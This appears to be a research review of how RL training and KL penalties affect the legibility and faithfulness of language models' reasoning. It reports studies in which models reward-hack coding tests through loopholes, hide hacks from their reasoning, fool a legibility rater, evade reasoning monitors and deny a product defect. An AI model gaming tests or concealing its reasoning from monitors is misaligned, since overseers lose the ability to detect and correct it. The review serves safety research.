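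To score legibility, they cut off each reasoning text at ten points, from the start to nine-tenths of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models read each fragment without seeing the question and guessed the writer's final answer. A guess counted if it matched that answer, whether or not the answer was right. This test draws on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) and rests on the idea that a reader who can follow a text can predict its conclusion. The legibility gap is the area between the two methods' scores across the cut-off points, and a negative gap means that the DAPO text was harder to follow.

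| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, first answer right | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Untrained model, last answer right | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| After DAPO | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, best version from each run | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility gap, versions of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

The table has two rows for the untrained models because they do not stop after answering. They go on to invent further questions, so the last answer in the text, which determines the reward, often belongs to the wrong problem. The two rows do not overlap, so the untrained Qwen model could already solve about 61% of the problems. Sullivan and Koller estimate that two-thirds of its gain under DAPO came from learning to stop. The untrained Llama and Gemma models could solve 8% and 3%, and had to learn something new.

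The gaps fit Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis that drift appears when the task is new to the model. The two models that had to learn something new were harder to follow than their supervised counterparts, but Qwen was not.

They then replaced the three readers with the other four models from the same group, so that, for example, a DAPO-trained Llama read the work of DAPO-trained Llamas from other seeds. The gap was −0.17 for Llama and −0.09 for Gemma, against +0.56 for Qwen. The Llama runs had therefore drifted in different directions from one another, as had the Gemma runs, even though the runs in each group started from the same model and used the same data. This weakens the case for monitoring a model with another model trained the same way. A KL penalty toward a shared frozen reference should reduce this drift by pulling every run toward the same point, but nobody has tested this.

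The size of these gaps is hard to interpret, but the area probably adds up the differences in guessing rates at the ten cut-off points. Qwen's +0.56 would be implausibly large as an average difference, because early fragments give readers almost no information about the answer. If the area is a sum, Llama's −0.24 means that readers guessed its answers two or three percentage points less often on average.

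### What the gap leaves open

None of the 30 runs uses a KL penalty, so the study shows drift without a penalty but not how a penalty would affect it. The study also doesn't score the untrained models' own text, which a KL penalty would keep a model close to. Instead, it compares against models trained to imitate short human solutions. Some of the gap may therefore come from supervised training making the text more readable, rather than from DAPO making it less readable.

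The score also depends on whether the reasoning is sound, not just whether it is legible. After DAPO, Llama still got three in four problems wrong, and the result of a muddled calculation is hard to guess even when the prose is plain. Comparing versions of similar accuracy removes part of this problem, and the gap remained in that comparison.

The sample texts are stilted but easy to read. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 and gives a 30% discount. The DAPO-trained Llama model calls the $100 "the total cost of the dog", subtracts the discount, and correctly reports that the grooming costs $70. In another, it writes 2 − 25 = 23 before giving the correct answer, 23. A step-by-step grader would mark down these false statements. A KL penalty would discourage them only to the extent that their wording is improbable under the base model, and a subtraction written in the wrong order probably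 isn't very improbable.

The models mostly appeared to use their reasoning text. Replacing it with a text of similar length from another problem made the original answer much less probable for all three models. The answer also became more probable as more of the text was available, except in some supervised Gemma runs used as the accuracy match.

The novelty explanation rests on three models, and the task was easy for only one of them, Qwen. Qwen also differs from the other two in its pretraining data and in many other ways, so the experiment cannot show whether the task's novelty or some other difference between the models explains the results. Varying problem difficulty for a single model would be a better test. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they used one dataset and very small models, and that the drift they saw is far milder than the gibberish in some released models' reasoning.

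### Paying a model to diverge

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (January 2026), from the AI safety mentorship programme SPAR, reports the only legibility experiment that varies the KL coefficient, β. The team used GRPO to train Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had already learned to imitate R1's reasoning. They tried eight values of β from −0.1 to 0.1, with the KL term in the loss and, in some runs, also in the reward. A language model, Grok 4 Fast, rated readability from 0 to 100, taking into account grammar, word choice, foreign text, wordiness and ease of understanding.

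A negative β rewards the model for diverging from the reference. The team hoped this would produce reasoning that worked but nobody could read. Instead, the models often kept their reasoning clear and correct, then added a long stretch of junk text at the end. In one example, the model solved the problem, then wrote repeated punctuation for hundreds of tokens. When the team asked the model what the odd tokens meant, it could not give an explanation tied to what it had written.

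This is unsurprising because the KL term sums divergence over tokens, so a token after the answer can add as much as one in the middle of a derivation, without any risk to the outcome reward. Models trained with a β of −0.05 and a low sampling temperature of 0.3 often stayed fully legible even after two passes through GSM8K, because they rarely sampled text strange enough to receive the reward for divergence.

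The team reports much less for positive values of β, the ones a developer would use. It gives accuracy on GSM8K and controllability, measured as how far a model cuts its use of the word "determine" when the prompt forbids it. Putting the KL term in both the reward and the loss gave slightly higher accuracy and lower controllability than putting it in the loss alone. The team gives no readability scores or sample texts from these runs, so it is unknown whether a β of 0.1 produced clearer text than 0.001, or whether either value made the text clearer or less clear than no penalty did.

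### Sampling temperature and stray words

Sampling temperature affected legibility more than anything else the SPAR team varied. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more likely. For example, if at each point in a text one sensible token has nearly all the probability and 1,000 out-of-place tokens have a probability of one in ten million each, a temperature above 1 raises the chance of sampling an out-of-place token.

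| Temperature | Chance of an out-of-place token | Expected number in 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | practically zero | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.01% | 0.03 |
| 1.3 | 0.4% | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 2.1% | 6.3 |

The experiments had a similar threshold. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small entropy bonus, several runs on GSM8K kept or improved their accuracy while their text filled with more and more odd tokens. At 1.3, or without the bonus, few or no odd tokens appeared. On Big-Math, a larger and harder collection of problems, a temperature of 1.5 produced illegible text even without the bonus, and the model kept using some illegible language when later sampled at a temperature of 1.

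The odd tokens do not seem to have contributed to the model's reasoning. The reasoning between them was sound, and the team thought the model had learned to ignore them. The team did not run the stricter test of deleting the tokens and measuring the effect, and it notes that a longer run might teach a model to use them. Several of the same tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", recurred across random seeds. Sullivan and Koller's runs, by contrast, diverged from one another, but they sampled at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.5. The first study probably observed noise that training failed to remove, while Sullivan and Koller probably observed a gradual change in how a model phrases its steps.

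A positive KL penalty should be better suited to reducing the noise. A word like "Schedulers" in the middle of a sum is very improbable under the reference model, so K1 in the reward would penalise it heavily, and even the capped version in the loss would do so at its maximum strength.

The SPAR team also imposed a token budget on reasoning, which did not produce the compact private shorthand that a length limit could encourage. With a budget of 50 tokens on every problem, the 7-billion-parameter model mostly stopped doing useful computation and adjusted its answers to hit the target length. With a budget that shrank gradually, it ended at about 180 tokens per response and 47% accuracy, down from a peak of 80%, and its text was generally legible, though not always coherent.

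### Text that became more typical of the base model

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) report a result that seems to contradict the idea of drift. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. At intervals they sampled text from the model in training and computed the text's perplexity under the base model (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token). Perplexity fell as training went on, so the model was increasingly writing text that was already highly probable under the base model.

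The paper's stated objective includes a KL penalty, but the appendix sets β to zero for the GRPO runs, following DAPO. The text therefore became more typical of the base model without any KL penalty. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that a reverse KL penalty would not prevent the loss of variety they observed. They did not test this, and base the argument on the known tendency of reverse KL to settle on one mode.

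Their explanation is that the model learns from its own samples, so correct solutions it writes often are reinforced more and crowd out correct solutions it seldom writes. One effect was that the Qwen2.5-Math models, which can solve a problem in prose or by writing code, steadily shifted from code to prose over training, even on a test set where code was more accurate at first.

This fits Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis reasonably well. The smaller Qwen model solved 59% of one standard problem set before training and 73% after, so it mostly needed to do more often what it could already do. Nguyen and colleagues did not test a model whose accuracy starts near zero.

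The perplexity of a model's text under the base model can also fall while the KL divergence rises. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and training makes the model always write the first. Perplexity falls from 1.84 to 1.43, while the reverse KL rises from zero to 0.36 nats. A KL penalty would push against this change, even though it makes the text more ordinary.

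Low perplexity also does not guarantee legible text, because an average can hide a few very odd words. If a 1,000-token text averages 0.3 nats per token under the base model, its perplexity is 1.35. If training lowers the average to 0.15 for most tokens but adds ten stray foreign words at 11.5 nats each, the perplexity still falls to 1.30. Endless repetition has low perplexity too, because a language model assigns high probability to a sentence that has already appeared ten times. The finding is good evidence against wholesale drift in these runs, but weaker evidence against occasional passages that a reader cannot follow.

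### Paying for illegible reasoning

In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* (2025), Fabien Roger used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on 7,500 competition problems, rewarding it both for right answers and for reasoning that did not look like mathematics or English. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the illegibility of the reasoning from 0 to 1. The longest runs lasted about 4,000 steps and generated about a billion tokens.

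When the rater had a simple prompt, the model learned to fool it by writing a long passage of nonsense and then solving the problem in ordinary prose. The rater gave the whole text a high illegibility score. Roger then changed the prompt so that the rater first had to find the lines that looked most like mathematics and grade only those. Against this stronger rater, the model never learned reasoning that was both illegible and useful, even after training ten times as long as it had needed to fool the weaker one. It wrote nonsense, and its accuracy stayed far below that of a model reasoning in plain language.

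This is partly due to the reward formula in that run, which gave any answer in the right format 0.5 + illegibility × (1 + correctness). Complete nonsense with a wrong answer earned 1.5, while a clear derivation with a right answer earned 0.5. A model that starts out unable to reason in coded text therefore has a strong incentive to give up on the mathematics. In another run, wrong answers earned nothing, and the reasoning stayed readable, though the model raised its illegibility score slightly by repeating its last line until it reached the length limit.

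Roger warns that the model was weak and that he did not search thoroughly for settings that might have worked. Even so, in both his runs and the SPAR project, small models rewarded for strange text did not learn to reason in it. Some kept their reasoning readable and put the strange text next to it, while others, in Roger's runs, wrote only nonsense and got far fewer answers right. A positive KL penalty would discourage both kinds of nonsense because it applies to every token. Neither experiment shows how the penalty would affect a model that reasons successfully in text people can't read, because neither produced such a model.

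Roger's first rater also shows that a model rewarded by a legibility judge can earn a good score by changing something that doesn't matter to the reader. A KL penalty avoids this problem because it doesn't use a judge, though it inherits any faults in the reference model.

### Forcing one language

The most common direct pressure on the readability of reasoning text concerns its language, and many more experiments have studied this. Some force the language at inference time. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found that asking a model to reason in the user's language mostly fails. When the prompt asked for French, the model almost always reasoned in English, and so did the full 671-billion-parameter R1. Starting the reasoning text with a sentence in the desired language worked much better but lowered accuracy. Larger models lost less accuracy, but the loss was still measurable on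 hard problems. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports the same pattern, with especially low accuracy in Swahili and Yoruba.

Other experiments reward the model for reasoning in a particular language. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) compared a reward for reasoning in English with a reward for reasoning in the language of the question. Both worked. Among models trained on a single language, 91% of attempts were in English under the first reward, and 95% were in the training language under the second. This kind of reward works only if the model already uses the target language at least sometimes before this training. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) added a reward of 1 when the reasoning matched the language of the question and 0 otherwise. The reasoning matched more consistently in most languages, but accuracy fell,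 most of all in languages with little training data.

In these studies, the accuracy losses come mostly from making the model reason in a language it knows less well, so they are weak evidence that legibility and performance conflict. English reasoning gave higher accuracy even for questions in other languages, and *GRPO Beyond English* suggests that rewarding it can partly make up for weak reasoning in the language of the question. An overseer who reads English would therefore be asking for the language these models already reason in best.

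Other papers have found that language consistency goes with better performance. *Think Natively* (2025) combined a strict reward for language consistency with a second reward for agreement between reasoning in different languages, and reported gains in both consistency and accuracy. The second reward adds information, so the gain in accuracy may have little to do with consistency. *Logic-RL* (2025), which trained models on logic puzzles, found that language mixing was associated with markedly worse reasoning. Mixing may harm reasoning, or models may mix languages when their reasoning is already going wrong. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that mixing is a useful shorthand, which was one possible explanation for the slight fall in R1's coding scores under its language reward.

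A language reward would also let through "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", which are English words, whereas a KL penalty would push against them.

### The missing run

No published run seems to change only the KL penalty and score the legibility of the result, but several come close. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) removed the penalty from GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B and found little difference in performance. *PrAg-PO* (2026) raised the penalty coefficient β to 0.04, which delayed the collapse of training but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) set β to zero for machine translation. Responses shortened at first and then lengthened, and most of the gain in quality came before the lengthening. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* plots the number of reasoning tokens with β at zero and at 0.005. These papers measure performance or length, which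 don't show whether a person could follow the text. If the teams kept their outputs, running a readability judge over them would be an easy first step.

A proper test could build on Sullivan and Koller's code, which is public and needs one GPU per run. It would train the same model on the same problems with a KL penalty toward a frozen copy of the starting model, setting β to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.1. Each nonzero value would be run once with K1 in the reward and once with K3 in the loss, because the two put very different pressure on rare words. With five seeds, that is 45 runs for each model. Dynamic sampling should be off, so that the penalty acts on every group. More runs could reset the reference every few hundred steps, as DeepSeek did.

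Models have to be compared at matched accuracy, because a model with a very large β learns almost nothing and so stays as readable as its reference, which would look like success. Sullivan and Koller's method of choosing versions with similar scores would handle this. The judge should see the question, rate right and wrong answers separately, and rate the reference model's own text as a baseline. Measuring how well models trained with other seeds can read each run's reasoning would show whether a shared reference model keeps the runs intelligible to one another.

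The same runs could test whether the penalty affects more than style. For each correct answer, a grader would check whether each step is valid. If readability rises with β while the share of valid steps stays level at matched accuracy, the penalty preserves only style. If both rise, the reference model's probabilities carry some information about sound reasoning.

The choice of model matters as much as the choice of β. Small models drift mildly at low temperatures and, in Roger's runs, could not find a useful illegible code even when training rewarded one. If a 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed readable without a penalty, that would therefore be weak evidence that larger models would too. The test needs a model large enough to benefit from private shorthand, and problems that it solves rarely at the start but often enough for training to make progress.

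## Experiments on whether the penalty hides what the model is doing

A model's reasoning text can be readable without matching what the model does. Only one published experiment seems to vary a KL penalty and measure this mismatch, and the penalty made it more common. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the experiment in a June 2026 blog post titled *Preliminary investigation*.

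### Coding tasks with known loopholes

The AISI team had been trying to reproduce a finding Anthropic reported in 2025, that models which learned reward hacking in coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The team trained open models on competitive programming problems in an environment with three known loopholes, each letting a program pass the tests without solving the problem. The system prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. The team kept only problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time, so using a loophole was almost the only way to earn the reward.

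An attempt earned 4 points if the tests passed and a smaller reward for placing its reasoning between the right markers. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The team trained with DAPO, adding back a reverse KL penalty toward the reference model. They compared penalty coefficients (β) of zero and 0.02. At 0.02, the penalty made up about 2 to 3% of the total loss.

Olmo-3-32b learned to hack with and without the penalty. A language model then read the attempts and flagged any mismatch between reasoning and code, such as code that uses a loophole the reasoning never mentions. Across three random seeds, the runs with the penalty consistently had more mismatches. The team trained Qwen-2.5-32b only once in each condition. Its reasoning was often unfaithful without the penalty, and the rate rose to nearly 100% with it. The team suspects that Qwen's high rate without the penalty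 comes from earlier fine-tuning on correct solutions to similar problems.

The effect first appeared in the team's March 2026 post, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Two runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model hacked at similar rates, but in the run with β at 0.02 the reasoning was much less faithful, even though the system prompt required both models' reasoning to match their output. In a typical unfaithful attempt, the model tried to solve the problem in its reasoning and then submitted code that used a loophole.

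The March post also had a judge flag gibberish in the output of these two runs. This is the closest any published work comes to a controlled test of how the penalty affects legibility. The post calls the run with the higher penalty "better" without saying by what measure. The remark may refer to gibberish, since that run was the less faithful of the two, but the comparison would still rest on one run at each penalty level.

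### Same reward, different penalty

The proposed mechanism starts from the fact that a successful hack earns 4 points whether or not the reasoning mentions it. If the model has to work out the hack in writing, attempts that contain the working succeed more often, so the reward reinforces reasoning that describes the hack. If the model can write the hack without working it out first, the reward no longer favours such reasoning. The reference model usually responds to these prompts with an earnest attempt at the problem, so the KL penalty then pulls the reasoning back toward earnest attempts. The code keeps using the loophole because the reward for passing the tests is much larger than the penalty for a few unusual lines.

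The table below uses invented numbers to compare two attempts in which the model submits the same loophole. Each number is the logarithm of one over the probability that the reference model gives the text.

| | Open hack | Silent hack |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | 30 nats | 0 nats |
| Code, given that reasoning | 2 nats | 10 nats |
| Total | 32 nats | 10 nats |
| Penalty at β = 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

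The reference model gives the loophole a lower probability after an earnest derivation, so the code in a silent hack incurs a larger penalty. The total is still lower, because the silent hack avoids the penalty for writing out a plan to cheat. A commenter on the post suggested the same comparison of total penalties. Golechha and colleagues also measured the divergence separately on reasoning and code, and the reasoning tokens diverged much less in the unfaithful model than in a model they had trained to be faithful. This is consistent with the mechanism but supports it only weakly, because a model that keeps writing the reference's earnest reasoning will show little divergence there whatever the cause.

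At the exact optimum derived earlier, a KL penalty preserves the reference model's distribution over reasoning for any given output. In the invented example, the reference reaches this loophole silently about 3.6 billion times as often as openly, because the totals differ by 22 nats and $e^{22}$ is about 3.6 billion. A model trained to the optimum would therefore also hack silently, as the reference does on the rare occasions when it hacks.

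It is unclear whether the real reference model's own hacks are almost all silent. Olmo runs trained without a penalty start from the same model and learn from its samples, so one would then expect them to hack silently more often than they did. Instead, they were more open about their hacks. But the outcome reward may have caused this openness. Early in training, an attempt that plans the loophole in writing is much more likely to use it than an earnest attempt is, so the reward favours the planning text until the model has learned to hack without it.

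If the silent hack cost 40 nats instead of 10, the optimum would favour the open hack by about 3,000 to 1. The usual GRPO code could still push toward silence, because it caps the push against any single token at β. Suppose the silent hack's 40 nats fall on four tokens that are very unlikely under the reference model, while the open hack's 30 nats of reasoning are spread over forty mildly unlikely ones. If the trained model is nearly certain of these tokens, the total push is about 4β against the silent hack and about 21β against the open reasoning. With this estimator, the number of unlikely tokens matters more than how unlikely they are, and explaining a plan takes many tokens.

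Anyone could check this directly by using the released training attempts to compare the total probability of open hacks with that of silent hacks under the original model. If the silent hacks are more probable, the result matches the theory. If the open hacks are more probable, the result comes from the way training departs from the optimum, and a different estimator might change it.

### Changing where the penalty falls

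The obvious fix is to apply the penalty only to the code and leave the reasoning text free. This roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning but did not remove it. (One sentence in the post states that the penalty applied "only on the reasoning". The heading, the figure caption and the rest of the discussion all state the opposite, so the sentence is probably a slip.)

If the penalty on reasoning tokens were the whole cause, this change should have returned the mismatch to its level in the runs without a penalty. In principle, a penalty on the code alone should even favour the open hack, since the loophole in the invented example incurs a penalty of 2 nats after open reasoning and 10 after earnest reasoning. But the loss applies the penalty to each code token separately and does not reward the earlier reasoning tokens for making the code less surprising. The remaining mismatch may arise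 because the same weights produce the reasoning and the code, so training the model to write code like the reference's may also make its reasoning more like the reference's.

A second variant kept the KL penalty on all tokens and subtracted 0.5 points whenever the judge found the reasoning unfaithful. Unfaithful reasoning fell to near zero, although the deduction was only an eighth of the reward for a successful hack. A larger deduction was unnecessary because the choice was between two texts that earned the same 4 points. With β at 0.02, a 0.5-point deduction equals 25 nats of divergence, slightly more than the 22 nats saved by staying silent in the invented example.

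This result depends on the judge more than the other results do, because the same model judge supplied both the training signal and the final measurement. The reasoning may have become honest, or the trained model may have learned to include whatever the judge counts as a disclosure. Golechha and colleagues raise the same concern. A judge not used in training or a hand-labelled sample would help separate the two possibilities.

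### Openness and broader misalignment

Golechha and colleagues also tested whether the hacking models misbehaved in other situations, such as by tampering with a monitoring system or framing a colleague. Models that hacked openly had significantly higher misalignment rates than those that hacked silently. This held for both the run without a KL penalty and the run that combined the penalty with the faithfulness reward, so distance from the reference model is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Golechha and colleagues suggest that models that reason openly about cheating may absorb the behaviour more deeply, while silent models may only memorise the loopholes.

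If so, developers who make a cheating model easier to monitor might also make it more misaligned, but the evidence for this trade-off is weak. In the March experiments, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had an average misalignment score of 4.0% without the KL penalty and 4.3% with it, although the penalty made its reasoning much less faithful. The post also warns that unfaithful reasoning can make misalignment harder to detect in the tests, so a model with such reasoning might look safer than it is.

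In a second project, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on a more varied set of hackable coding tasks. They used no KL penalty and didn't tell the models about the loopholes. Both models often hacked the reward, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, but their scores on the tests for broader misalignment stayed near zero. Openly planning a hack therefore doesn't always lead to misbehaviour elsewhere, though the two projects differed in their models, tasks and prompts.

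### How far the result extends

Golechha and colleagues expect the penalty to hide a hack only when a loophole exists and the model can exploit it without written reasoning. Their table of predictions, organized by condition, reduces to three cases when a loophole exists.

| Model can hack without writing about it | KL penalty | Predicted reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| No | On or off | Describes the hack, because the reward reinforces the working |
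| Yes | On | Looks earnest, because only the penalty acts on it |
| Yes | Off | Describes the hack by default, but may drift |

Their runs are relevant to the second and third cases. The first case relies partly on Emmons and colleagues (2025), who found that models have more trouble evading a monitor when a task is hard enough to require written reasoning.

The AISI environment made silent hacking easy. The same three loopholes worked on every problem and the system prompt described them, so a model could memorise a few lines of code and use them everywhere. To test how common such environments might be, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini to find known exploits in several existing test environments without writing any reasoning, and they almost always could. Safety training usually stops such models from using the exploits, so the test shows only that they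 can hack silently.

It is harder to tell whether large developers use a KL penalty. Golechha and colleagues write that most open training recipes, including those for the DeepSeek and Kimi models, have a reverse KL penalty or an equivalent term. But Lambert's survey found neither a penalty nor a reference model in the Kimi models from K2 to K3. The developers of the leading proprietary models do not publish these details.

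The third prediction, that unpenalised models describe their hacks by default, is the least certain. Qwen was often unfaithful even without a penalty. Yudelson and Ivanov never saw Kimi K2.5 state that it was going to cheat, although it hacked often and had no KL penalty. In one of the March experiments, the larger Olmo model learned about the loopholes from invented documents before reinforcement learning, read about them again in its prompt, and hacked without mentioning them. The post reports a β of zero for its other runs with invented documents but doesn't clearly state β for this one. If β was also zero here, a model very similar to the one in the main experiment stopped mentioning the loopholes without any penalty.

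These cases suggest that a KL penalty is one of several causes of silent hacking. Differences between models may matter more than β. Fine-tuning a model to write clean solutions may be enough to keep it silent about hacks, as the AISI team suspects happened with Qwen. GPT-OSS learned to write two separate reasoning texts, one after the other, and to describe the hack in only one of them. A monitor that read only the other would have missed it.

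Golechha and colleagues call their work preliminary, and no independent team seems to have repeated the comparison as of early October 2026. The main result comes from two β values, with three seeds for one model and one run per condition for another. A commenter also asked whether anyone had checked the judge against hand labels, which would be useful because a model can mention a loophole indirectly. Still, the effect went in the same direction in every comparison the team reported, and the mechanism would make the effect plausible in other settings where a model can hack without planning.

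The penalty does not prevent reward hacking either. In the March sweep, which covered β values from 0 to 0.1, models learned to hack faster when β was lower, but most learned eventually at most values. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found no useful protection from the penalty when a model judge supplied the reward. However, removing the penalty to avoid silent hacking may also remove some protection against gibberish. Yudelson and Ivanov discarded the end of their GPT-OSS run because the model had begun to write random tokens in a small share of attempts. They suspect a problem with their training settings, but a KL penalty toward a frozen reference would have pushed against those tokens.

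### Is a KL penalty pressure on the reasoning?

Developers worry about rewarding or punishing reasoning text directly, because a model that loses points for writing about a hack may keep hacking and stop writing about it. Golechha and colleagues argue that a developer who uses a KL penalty is also optimising the reasoning text, even if no grader reads it. For a fixed model, the penalty has the same average effect as subtracting β times K1, the log-ratio defined earlier, from the reward of each reasoning token. They want developers who claim not to optimise reasoning text to disclose any such implicit rewards. Other possible implicit rewards include bonuses for high entropy and methods that train one model to match another's token probabilities. Sampling settings such as temperature can also shape the text without appearing in the gradient.

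Their argument uses a framework from Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (March 2026), which splits the reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the reasoning text. The two parts can relate in three ways:

- They are in conflict if text that scores well on the reasoning reward cannot describe the computation that the output reward requires. An example is a penalty for mentioning a hack in a task where hacking is how the model earns its reward.
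- They are orthogonal if some text can score well and still describe the computation. A reward for reasoning in capital letters is orthogonal, because a model can announce a hack in capitals.
- They are aligned if writing high-scoring text helps the model reach a good output. A reward for valid reasoning steps, which is a form of process supervision, can do this.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the framework on two tasks, inserting a hidden flaw into code and tracking a series of coin flips. Rewards that conflicted with the output reward made the reasoning harder to monitor, while orthogonal and aligned rewards did not. The models also found conflicting rewards harder to satisfy, which the researchers attribute to a strong tendency to reason transparently.

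Whether a KL penalty is aligned with, orthogonal to, or in conflict with the outcome reward depends on the reference model and the task. On an ordinary mathematics problem, the reference already writes derivations that describe the needed calculation, so the penalty is roughly orthogonal to the reward. It may even be slightly aligned if the reference is good at mathematics and assigns low probability to wrong steps. The penalty and the reward conflict when only cheating succeeds and the reference rarely writes about cheating.

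The AISI result fits this classification only loosely. The definition of conflict concerns computation done in the reasoning text, and Kaufmann and colleagues focus mainly on tasks where the model needs that text. The AISI models didn't need to reason in writing to use a loophole that their prompt had described. The framework does not clearly predict a problem when there is no necessary written computation for the text to omit. To apply it, Golechha and colleagues have to count the decision to cheat as part of what the text should describe. That is a reasonable standard for monitoring, but it is broader than the one the coin-flip experiment tests. The difference may also explain why a penalty of 2 to 3% of the loss was enough in the AISI runs, while Kaufmann and colleagues found conflicting rewards hard to optimise, since a model gives up little by leaving out text it doesn't need.

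### Pressure on the output alone

OpenAI researchers found that training against a monitor of the reasoning can make models hide misbehaviour, and recommended training only against monitors that see the output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, shows that this can obscure reasoning too, even when no reward is applied to the reasoning text. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may also start writing safe-looking reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Second, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so when the output earns a reward, training reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

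In one of the paper's experiments, Qwen3-8B had to submit an answer by running a script, and the only reliable way to find the answer was to read the script's source code. A penalty applied to outputs that mentioned the checking code. The model kept submitting right answers, so it must still have been reading the file, but its reasoning mentioned doing so less often. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B answered questions that came with a hint giving away a randomised answer. A penalty on outputs that mentioned the hint also reduced mentions of it in the reasoning, but the model kept using the hint.

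The paper tests a fix for each route. The first uses separate models for the reasoning and the output, so the two no longer share weights. The second drops the part of the gradient that reinforces reasoning based on the output penalty. In two of the three settings, the fixes improved monitorability with similar or better task performance. In the third, the hint setting, they lowered the reward, and using both together brought it close to zero.

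These findings make it less surprising that a KL penalty on code alone left half of the AISI models' unfaithfulness in place. However, the KL penalty is a less direct pressure on the reasoning than a penalty for mentioning a hint, because it targets unusual code rather than specific content. Training separate reasoning and output models in the AISI environment would test whether shared weights are responsible.

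### Rewards that tie reasoning to output

Instead of restraining the text, training can reward a close connection between reasoning and output. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues propose a reward based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the question, $Z$ the reasoning text, and $Y$ a property of the output that an overseer cares about, such as whether it hacks the tests. They prove that an ideal monitor gains at most $\sqrt{2I(Y;Z\mid X)}$ in accuracy from reading the reasoning as well as the question. If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats of information about whether the model hacked, the gain is at most 20 percentage points.

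Since $Y$ may be unknown during training, their reward uses the information that the reasoning carries about the whole output. For attempt $i$ in a group of $K=16$, the estimate is

$$\hat I_i=\ln\pi_\theta(o_i\mid z_i,x)-\ln\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_\theta(o_i\mid z_k,x)$$

The first term is the log-probability of the output after its own reasoning, and the second is the log of its average probability after all the reasoning texts in the group. The estimate is highest, at ln(16) or about 2.8 nats, when the output is likely after its own reasoning and practically impossible after the other fifteen texts. If the model submits the same loophole regardless of the reasoning it has just written, the estimate is near zero, because that code is equally likely after any of the texts.

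The estimate would also be near zero if all sixteen attempts openly announced the same loophole and then used it, because the code would again be equally likely after every text. In an environment like AISI's, where one loophole works on every problem, the reward would therefore discourage a universal hack more than it would encourage the model to disclose it.

Anwar and colleagues tested the reward with 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models in three hackable tasks. In one, the model saw two of a program's three tests and could write code that passed only those two. In another, the grader for hard mathematics problems accepted any negative number. In the third, the model translated mathematical statements into a formal language, and the grader checked only that the result compiled, so an empty but valid statement passed.

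In the mathematics and translation tasks, training on the task reward alone sharply reduced the accuracy of a monitor that read the reasoning. The reasoning looked like genuine work, including correct intermediate steps, but the output then exploited the grader. Adding a reward for passing the monitor reduced its accuracy further in all three tasks. The mutual-information reward kept monitor accuracy high on the coding and mathematics tasks but had a weaker effect on translation. With this reward, hacking disappeared during training on the coding task, never emerged in mathematics and fell on translation, which fits the prediction that the reward discourages a universal hack. The settings listed for the translation runs do not include β, so the obscured reasoning there can't be attributed to a KL penalty or to its absence.

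The same team also used the reward to repair models whose reasoning text had already become less informative. The repair stage adds a divergence penalty only on the output given the reasoning, which keeps the model's answers close to the starting model's while letting the reasoning text change freely. The penalty uses a clipped χ² term instead of KL. In one test, the team trained GPT-OSS-120b to reason more briefly and then applied the repair. A judge model scored the reasoning text for legibility and for coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reproduce the output.

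| GPT-OSS-120b on graduate-level science questions | Median reasoning length (tokens) | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 886 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| After training for brevity | 256 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Then repaired, β = 0.05 | 341 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Then repaired, β = 0.01 | 598 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Legibility barely changed, while coverage dropped by 15 points and then mostly recovered, so a developer who tracked only legibility would have missed the drop. Accuracy stayed between 45% and 47%. The reasoning became longer as coverage recovered, and the smaller penalty on the output brought back more of the missing steps.

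In another test, the starting model had learned from invented company documents to deny a product defect and to keep this out of its reasoning. It denied the defect outright in 75.7% of cases, and a monitor judged its honesty correctly 72.8% of the time. After 200 steps of the repair, the model disclosed the defect every time and the monitor was always right. The training rewarded neither honesty nor disclosure. It is unclear why the repair changed the model's behaviour as well as the reasoning, since the penalty on outputs should have favoured keeping its answers the same.

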